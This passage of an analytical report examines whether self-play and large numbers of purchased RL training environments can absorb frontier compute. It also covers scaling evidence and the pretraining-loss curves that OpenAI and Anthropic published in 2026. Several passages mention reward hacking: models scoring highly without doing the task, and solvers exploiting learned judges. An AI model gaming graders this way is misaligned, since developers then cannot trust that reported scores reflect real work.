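The scenario requires the new method to improve frontier models in general. Self-play works best where a program can check the answers, so the scenario depends largely on whether the skill gained there carries over to other work.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Absolute Zero*, whose models trained only on programming tasks. The general model's mathematics score rose by 10.9 points and the programming model's by 15.2, compared with an average of only 0.65 for models trained on human-made programming problems. Wei and colleagues' model got better at fixing bugs described in ordinary English, though it saw no such descriptions during self-play. Liang and colleagues found a smaller effect on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands. Self-play on bug repair raised the score from 11.0% to 13.1%, and the version with a stronger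 model raised it to 17.2%. Imitation of the stronger model alone, on thousands of bugs, lowered it to 9.8%.

All of these skills still have answers that a program can check. The gains were also uneven. The general model in *Absolute Zero* lost 1.9 points on one of its three coding tests even as it improved at mathematics. These results provide little evidence about tasks such as judging whether an argument is convincing or choosing a research question.

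Self-play can reach such tasks by replacing the checker with a model. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge model scores the answers, the proposer looks for tasks on which the solver scores badly, and the solver learns to score higher. Zhao and colleagues avoided learned judges because the solver may learn to give answers that the judge scores highly but that aren't good. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't check their answers perfectly, so an imperfect judge may be good enough.

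That hope has some early support. Wei and colleagues cite one experiment in which self-play made a model better at following instructions, and another in which problems based on real documents improved general reasoning more than problems invented without them. The second result suggests that self-play outside mathematics and programming would still need human text as a source of problems and of facts for checking answers. Self-play could then get more out of the existing text, but that text would limit what the model could learn.

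## Can many more training environments absorb the compute?

A model can also practise on tasks that others have prepared, which avoids the drift and repetition that occur in self-play. Frontier laboratories now buy and build such tasks in large numbers. With millions of good ones, they could put a great deal of spare compute to use.

### What an environment contains

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for Epoch AI, distinguish an environment from the tasks inside it. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and everything that determines their effects, such as files, settings and the starting state of a simulated program. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually an automatic test or a language model that scores the attempt against a list of criteria.

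One environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, with a task to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for a given city and dates. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, an environment often has only one task, because setting up another code repository takes little work.

### One task, from creation to model update

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the coding model's developers turn a bug fix from a public project, along with the tests added for it, into a task. The fix becomes the reference solution, the tests become the grader, and a newly written description serves as the model's instructions.

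A program then has to rebuild the project as it stood before the fix and install the other software the project needs. This often fails. Better tools for installing that software and running the tests raised the developers' success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. Even a build that looks successful can be useless, because a test command may finish without an error but not run the intended tests.

The model now attempts the task, say 16 times. In each attempt it reads files, edits them and runs commands. The grader then checks that the bug is gone and everything else still works. If four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training usually rescales these differences, then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

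As in self-play, the model learns nothing when every attempt at a task gets the same score, so Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but only an 8% chance in four. One interviewee would discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

### Why the signal is thin

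In pretraining, every token gives feedback. At a loss of 1.8, each token carries on average about 2.6 bits of information that the model had not predicted, so 100,000 tokens carry about 260,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 100,000 tokens may end in a single pass or fail. If the chance of success is p, that result carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is one half and only 0.14 when p is 2%. The model also has to generate the tokens before it can train on them, which adds about a third to the compute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same compute.

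However, bits are a crude measure of usefulness, because much of the information in ordinary text concerns the writer's choice of words, while the result of an attempt concerns what the developer wants to improve.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining, because generating text is less efficient than training on it. An hour of chip time therefore yields roughly half as many useful operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

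### More compute on the same tasks

The largest public study of these returns is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). It used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tested the model on another 1,000 problems from the same collection. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. Bailey and colleagues later fitted the same curve to self-play, with the number of attempts in place of compute.

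The steepness B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the group's best recipe. At that value, compared with the compute needed for half the eventual gain, a run needs a third as much to make 10% of the gain and three times as much to make 90%. Most of the improvement therefore falls within a ninefold increase in compute. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run also closely matched the next 50,000.

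ScaleRL had a ceiling of 61% in a comparison with other recipes. Longer answers, larger batches and a bigger model raised the ceiling. A version of Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%. Many other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

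The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues used extra compute to go over the same problems again. Their ceiling is therefore the limit a developer reaches by adding chips without adding tasks, similar to the way repeated text stops helping in pretraining.

Ord tried to estimate the returns at the frontier from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Since that is about half the gain, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much of it. The training curve for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to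 88% with 10,000 times as much training.

Ord then compares this with the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute from one GPT generation to the next. That increase is equivalent, according to earlier estimates, to using about 1,000 times as much compute when answering. Ord's conversion puts the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning compute at a millionfold.

This chain of conversions is fragile. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts contain few data points and that better methods can change the slope substantially. ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a common older method, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training cost. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied environments have probably raised the returns since then,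 so Ord's 10,000 is better read as describing 2024 and early 2025 than as a constant.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that returns to compute are steady but differ between environments. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind and rated them by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in the game Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, less than half the gain Jones found in Hex. A 240-point lead means winning about 80% of comparisons. The trend held for runs with up to 100 times more compute than those used to fit it.

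In Craftax, however, the best model size did not always rise with compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law. This matters to a developer who wants to put a lot of compute into new environments at once.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's summary of *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining had, and scores on Cursor's own benchmark were still rising, as Digital Applied reports.

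Pretraining still matters for the training that follows it. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, for the next version, Cursor first trained an existing open model on more text, mostly code, and found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise found, using chess, that longer pretraining kept helping when a model could make many attempts. More environments would therefore ease a shortage of text, but text would still matter.

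### More environments instead of more attempts

New tasks can improve a model beyond the point where repeating old ones stops helping. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University and ByteDance, describes training on up to 1,978 environments in which a model uses software tools to look up and change records. The average score on parts of three benchmarks rose as the number of environments grew.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the usual pattern as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the number of environments yields roughly the same gain. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 environments would help only about as much as going from 100 to 200. The survey adds that even these gains soon level off if the environments are too alike.

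*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, since going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Variety can matter more than the number of tasks. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), one Llama model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 20,000 generated problems of four different kinds. The second model did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on, and more often solved a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more practice under one set of rules can't replace practice under new rules, which would mean that a model trained on a million bug fixes would still be poorly prepared for accounting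 software.

### Who builds them, and for how much

Specialised start-ups, older data-labelling companies and the laboratories' own teams all build environments. Scale AI, long a supplier of labelled data, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Investors have put $40 million into Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) and $16 million into Plato, which simulates workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

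Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost up to $20,000. A copied website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

Quality control is a limit as well as money. Interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them, and one complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful for training. Their most common concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Making a grader robust against it usually takes many rounds of testing and repair.

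Models now do much of the work of building training environments. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team had an agent build 807,693 software environments from proposed code changes on GitHub. The agent repeatedly checked its own work and looked for ways the tests could be cheated.

The agents in *Agent-World* search the web for real data on a theme, put it into a database and write tools for using it. To make a task, a program can pick and run a plausible sequence of these tools. A model then writes a question that the result answers, so the correct answer is known in advance. Quality control is fairly loose, because a tool only has to pass more than half of its tests.

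Published counts of training environments have grown quickly, although they measure different things. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 30,000 programming tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones.

| Work | Year | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 2025 | mathematics problems | about 53,000 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | 2026 | tasks for agents | 230,000 |
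| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | software environments | 807,693 |
| *Agent-World* | 2026 | tool environments | 1,978 |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | 2026 | software environments | over 100,000 |

### How much compute the tasks could use

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate how much compute one task uses. They expected each attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts per task, and at the $15 per million tokens that customers then paid for Grok 4's output, a task would use $480 of compute in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They conclude that laboratories should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, because saving money on the task would waste the compute used to train on it.

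Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. At $2,400 of compute per task, using all of it for reinforcement learning would take about 8 million tasks. Buying those tasks at $1,000 each would cost $8 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. A billion dollars would buy a million tasks, enough to use $2.4 billion of compute.

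Purchased tasks could thus absorb a good part of a laboratory's compute, but not all of it at near current budgets. The Qwen team's 807,693 environments could absorb another $1.9 billion of compute on the same assumptions. A laboratory could also use any amount of compute by repeating its tasks, but with the diminishing returns that Khatri and colleagues measured.

### A step change or more of the trend?

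Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments and so has an interest in demand for them. In June 2025 they predicted that reinforcement learning would improve suddenly, as language models did with GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers adapted each language model to one narrow task at a time. GPT-3, trained on far more text, could pick up many tasks from a few examples. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, and that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

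They measure training tasks by how long people would need to do them. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. Scaling that run up a thousandfold, to about 6×10^26 FLOP, would require about 6,000 years of tasks. They consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude for matching frontier pretraining.

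They propose drawing the environments from existing software. In replication training, a model gets a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original, so the correct answers come from the original. They concede that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that such training would teach management or planning outside software.

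Their later essay on task prices makes a sudden change harder to believe. Ten thousand years of round-the-clock work is about 11 million eight-hour tasks. At $2,000 each, these would cost $22 billion, and according to the essay, experts would spend months carefully building them. Supply would then grow with the number of competent builders, unless tasks could be replicated or built automatically much more cheaply without losing quality.

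In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejected the idea of a sudden gain. He agreed that better environments would matter a good deal, but thought they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024. In his view, a steady trend normally consists of many such advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it, and progress would slow without new ones.

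Greenblatt argues that even if companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, the net gain from doing so would be small, because the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as valuable. Environments could still break the trend if they were a far better investment than everything else, but he saw little public evidence of that. He counts perhaps two massive breaks in about twenty years, deep learning at scale and generative pretraining, so he doesn't rule out a third.

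Another reply is that models might soon improve themselves by building good environments on their own. Greenblatt expected them to help people build mediocre ones first, which would make the gain more gradual. He guessed that engineers take a few days to design a new class of high-quality environment, and that models might be able to do this reliably in about three years. The Qwen team's collection appeared only five months later, but its agent mass-produced one familiar kind of environment from human-written code and tests. The higher build rate for KAT-Coder-V2.5 also came from better tools, which is the kind of gradual progress Greenblatt described.

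The published experiments support Greenblatt's view on speed. Adding environments helps less as their number grows, and none of these results shows the acceleration that Barnett and colleagues predict. The results don't rule it out, because the *Agent-World* models have only 8 and 14 billion parameters and nobody has published a comparable test with frontier compute and thousands of truly different environments.

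### A gain from a small base

Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started with so little compute. In another essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord notes that pretraining compute rose about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Laboratories had to pay for nearly all of that increase. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute had also grown about a millionfold by November 2025, but that this had at most doubled the total cost of training. The table shows why, with pretraining compute set to 1.

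| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to total training compute, while the last multiplies it nearly tenfold. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and had room for another jump or two in reasoning ability. After that, laboratories would have to weigh more reinforcement learning against every other use of their chips. They can scale reinforcement learning up to match pretraining only once, so any burst of progress from doing so cannot be repeated.

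This argument limits what more compute can do, but better environments could still increase the gain from each operation. Such an improvement would bring benefits faster now than in 2024, because laboratories already use a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning. By Ord's conversion, however, even a tenfold gain in efficiency would help only about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

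## Has such a jump already happened?

Two recent episodes resemble the scenario. Late in 2024 the press reported that larger models had fallen short of their developers' expectations, just as a new kind of model was starting to set records. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining had barely improved for almost three years and then improved very quickly. Each episode fits the scenario only if a shortage of text caused the slowdown and a new source of training signal ended it.

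### The Orion disappointment

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. By November, employees were telling The Information, a technology publication, that the finished model beat its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. According to the passages quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter, Orion was better with language but perhaps no better at programming, and it looked more expensive to run. Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several major laboratories. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, though the newsletter points out that this conclusion suited him because his new company had much less money than its rivals.

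The employees and researchers who spoke to The Information said the reason was that companies were running out of good data, and that the synthetic data used to fill the gap made the new model too much like the old ones. This explanation fits the data wall. It is the most direct testimony that a frontier laboratory ran short of text, but the sources are anonymous and gave no figures.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Loss figures the company published much later show that the extra scale did help. On a test of predicting unseen code, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. No other OpenAI model between GPT-4 and the end of 2025 had a loss that low.

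But OpenAI could match GPT-4.5's usefulness more cheaply. Two months later it released GPT-4.1, whose loss of 0.902 was hardly better than GPT-4o's. Yet GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost the same as GPT-4.5's 137.6. The index, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

### Reasoning models

By the time of the Orion reports, OpenAI had already found a better use for its chips in reinforcement learning. It had used this method to train its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it released in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6.

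Scores made an immediate gain and also began rising faster. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, about 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model of the time. At 6 points a year, that is 15 months of progress. The gain looks more abrupt among OpenAI's models alone. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 129.4 in November 2024, a gain of 3 points in 20 months. A month later, o1 scored 13 points higher. OpenAI reports a single loss for GPT-4o and o1, so better pretraining can't explain the difference.

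Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape is uncertain.

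The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories had not been training models for that setup. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may have been weaker in other kinds of work.

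Of the four conditions, this episode most clearly meets the one requiring an unlocking method. Reinforcement learning soon achieved more than a larger pretraining run had. It also spread quickly, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 139.7 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. But laboratories then spent well over a year scaling the method up, and the index rose steadily during that time.

The conditions about text and surplus compute fit much less well. The largest open training sets more than doubled between Llama 3 in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, so developers could still find more text. Surplus chips also didn't have to sit idle until the new method arrived, because o1-preview came out before the bad news about Orion. Reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that it didn't need a surplus.

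### One speed-up for each laboratory?

The index shows the best model from any company, which can hide each company's own progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still being updated in late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) looks at the companies separately. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic had no similar speed-up that year, but its pace of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then caught up.

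nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be attributed simply to large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there a year later than at OpenAI. Many people attributed it instead to coding agents that help with AI research. But each laboratory seems to have sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If coding agents had sped up the whole industry a second time, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace.

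Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best models gained about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then another 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, a rate of 23 a year. The scores are noisy, though, and can be read in other ways. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode, scored 7.5 points more than the company's previous best, which looks like a smaller version of the o1 jump.

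dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a chart of Anthropic's progress and saw a mixture. One substantial jump came with Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and afterwards the slope was about 1.63 times as steep as before. The gain from Mythos would then be a one-off, while the steeper slope could continue.

On any of these readings, laboratories start using a new method in different years, so the industry's overall trend changes less sharply than that of the first laboratory to use it.

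### OpenAI's loss record

Laboratories normally keep their pretraining losses secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why the company published its own. He wants developers to agree on limits for AI progress and proposes loss as one way to set them. He accepts that competitors now have a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

The chart has 13 points for released models and one for an unreleased model. OpenAI measured the loss for each on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the losses. The table's last column gives Epoch AI's index scores where available.

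| Date | Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 126.2 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 126.0 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o / o1 | 0.904 | 128.8 / 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.902 | 137.5 / 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 / 5.1 | 0.893 | 150.0 / 149.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 153.3 |
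| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex / 5.4 | 0.871 | 156.2 / 156.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 158.7 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 161.1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | – |
| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.732 | – |

GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 gave it 41%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 47% within another eleven months.

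In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) describe how METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 released points. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken nearly six years.

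The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts it between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Only five of the points date from February 2026 or later. The fit also leaves out the unreleased model, and including it would make the recent fall steeper.

How unusual the later fall looks also depends on the baseline. The earlier slope includes the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss fell by only 0.009 a year, which would make the later fall about 15 times as fast. But that rate is low partly because of the choice of models. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive, and OpenAI then went back to models that predicted text less well. OpenAI's lowest loss to date fell by 0.019 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, about the usual rate, and then stayed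 almost unchanged for a year, until GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Did the models become more capable faster?

A sudden fall in loss matters for the scenario only if the models can also do more. The evidence that they can is mixed. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. Likewise, in the table, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.060 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its index score rose at about 13.5 points a year, slightly below the trend since 2024.

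Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when their base models' loss stays the same. Their index scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%, so about half of the progress accompanied better pretraining. If the same split held at OpenAI, a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining would have almost quadrupled the pace of the index. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to closed models, and OpenAI's record gives good reason to doubt that it does.

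Loss doesn't capture most of what reinforcement learning adds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training after pretraining.

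In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for the missing break. A model can score well on benchmarks because its base model predicts text well, or because it makes good use of a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's models have differed in how much they rely on each. By this account, reasoning drove the scores up while the loss was flat, and in 2026 pretraining accounted for more of the gains. The overall pace could then stay the same even though its source had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its full reports.

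Some abilities did seem to arrive abruptly. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki says that OpenAI's tests on unsolved mathematical problems began to produce one major result after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an internal model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Steady improvement in prediction can therefore bring a sudden change in a particular field, and an index averaged over many benchmarks would mostly hide that change.

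### Stored-up research and chips

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the explanation closest to the scenario. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a new base model, codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. That is when METR's line bends. Five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. The dates leave enough time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary human research and then use its accumulated chips in a few successively larger runs.

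gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". Some of the account depends on outside guesses about which base model belongs to which product.

Many research advances also become valuable only in large runs, which would explain why their gains might all arrive together. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory that can't get a larger run to work would see little benefit from such discoveries until it succeeded, when it would benefit from several at once.

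The best support comes from Pachocki, who has seen the internal evidence. 日本時事新聞 reports that in a footnote he attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and only part to automation. He doesn't divide the gain between research and compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the two.

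If gw is right, the fast progress should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog and caught up with its supply of chips. By November 2026 there was no sign of it ending. Each new model still lowered the loss by 0.02 or more, and the unreleased model's loss was another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### Better data

Better training text could also lower the loss, and if it did, the episode would match the scenario much more closely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such improvements had helped in the past. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text collection and a public recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on different combinations of collection and recipe and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

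Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer data helped old models and training methods about as much as new ones.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They expect careful text selection to matter less at the frontier, because a large model has room for mediocre material that would crowd out better material in a small one. They add that much research on models was meant to make larger runs possible, a benefit their comparison doesn't measure.

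A factor of 12 over six years is a factor of about 1.5 a year. For better data to explain the break in OpenAI's curve, data would have had to start improving much faster in 2026. Large-scale synthetic data might produce such a speedup, but Patel and Han didn't test it, and OpenAI hasn't said that it caused the break.

Because OpenAI measures loss on code, the mix of training text also matters. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the dull but useful choices in pretraining. A company that trains on more code, or on code that resembles its own, will get a lower loss on this test without improving as much at everything else. If this explains the break, the break should be smaller on ordinary prose than on code. Ivanov's results for open models didn't depend on whether he used prose or code, but nobody has published the comparison for OpenAI's models.

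### Research with AI help

Many people suspect that AI systems now speed up the building of their successors. If so, the speedup should continue and perhaps grow, because each better model would help build the next. It should also appear at every lab that has strong coding agents.

The timing makes it hard to credit the start of the acceleration to models helping design pretraining. OpenAI's chart marks GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as the point where its models became useful programmers. Those are also the first models in the steep part of the curve, and they can't have helped design their own pretraining.

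OpenAI published more evidence on 18 November, after asking its pretraining staff where their important ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, every idea they named came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and some said Codex had supplied a key insight. More than 80% of the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra had already happened by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI asked only about ideas, so AI help with writing code and running experiments could still have contributed to that earlier fall.

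Outside evaluators have looked most closely at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from the assessment that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research, and attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning rather than to AI labour.

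A doubling would be important, but it is much smaller than the sevenfold change in OpenAI's curve. AI help more plausibly explains why the fall would continue than why it started.

### A fault in the measurement

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Models may score better on a small set drawn from one company's code because they are familiar with that company's habits, or with software libraries that didn't exist when the older models were trained.

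Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k for GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens raise it even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would correspond to 0.959 on the new scale, and GPT-4o's improvement over it would be 0.055 instead of 0.009.

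OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, correcting for it now would make the years from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look less flat and the later acceleration somewhat less sharp. But the curve from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would still be nearly flat, and the steep fall of 2026 would remain unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again. Reporting the loss per byte of text would remove the problem, and a second test set would show whether the rest of the curve looks the same on other text.

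### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 a second laboratory, Anthropic, published its record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the loss values, along with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Those scores are higher than Epoch AI's for recent models, so the two shouldn't be mixed.

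| Date | Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August 2026 | unreleased model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
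| September 2026 | unreleased model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
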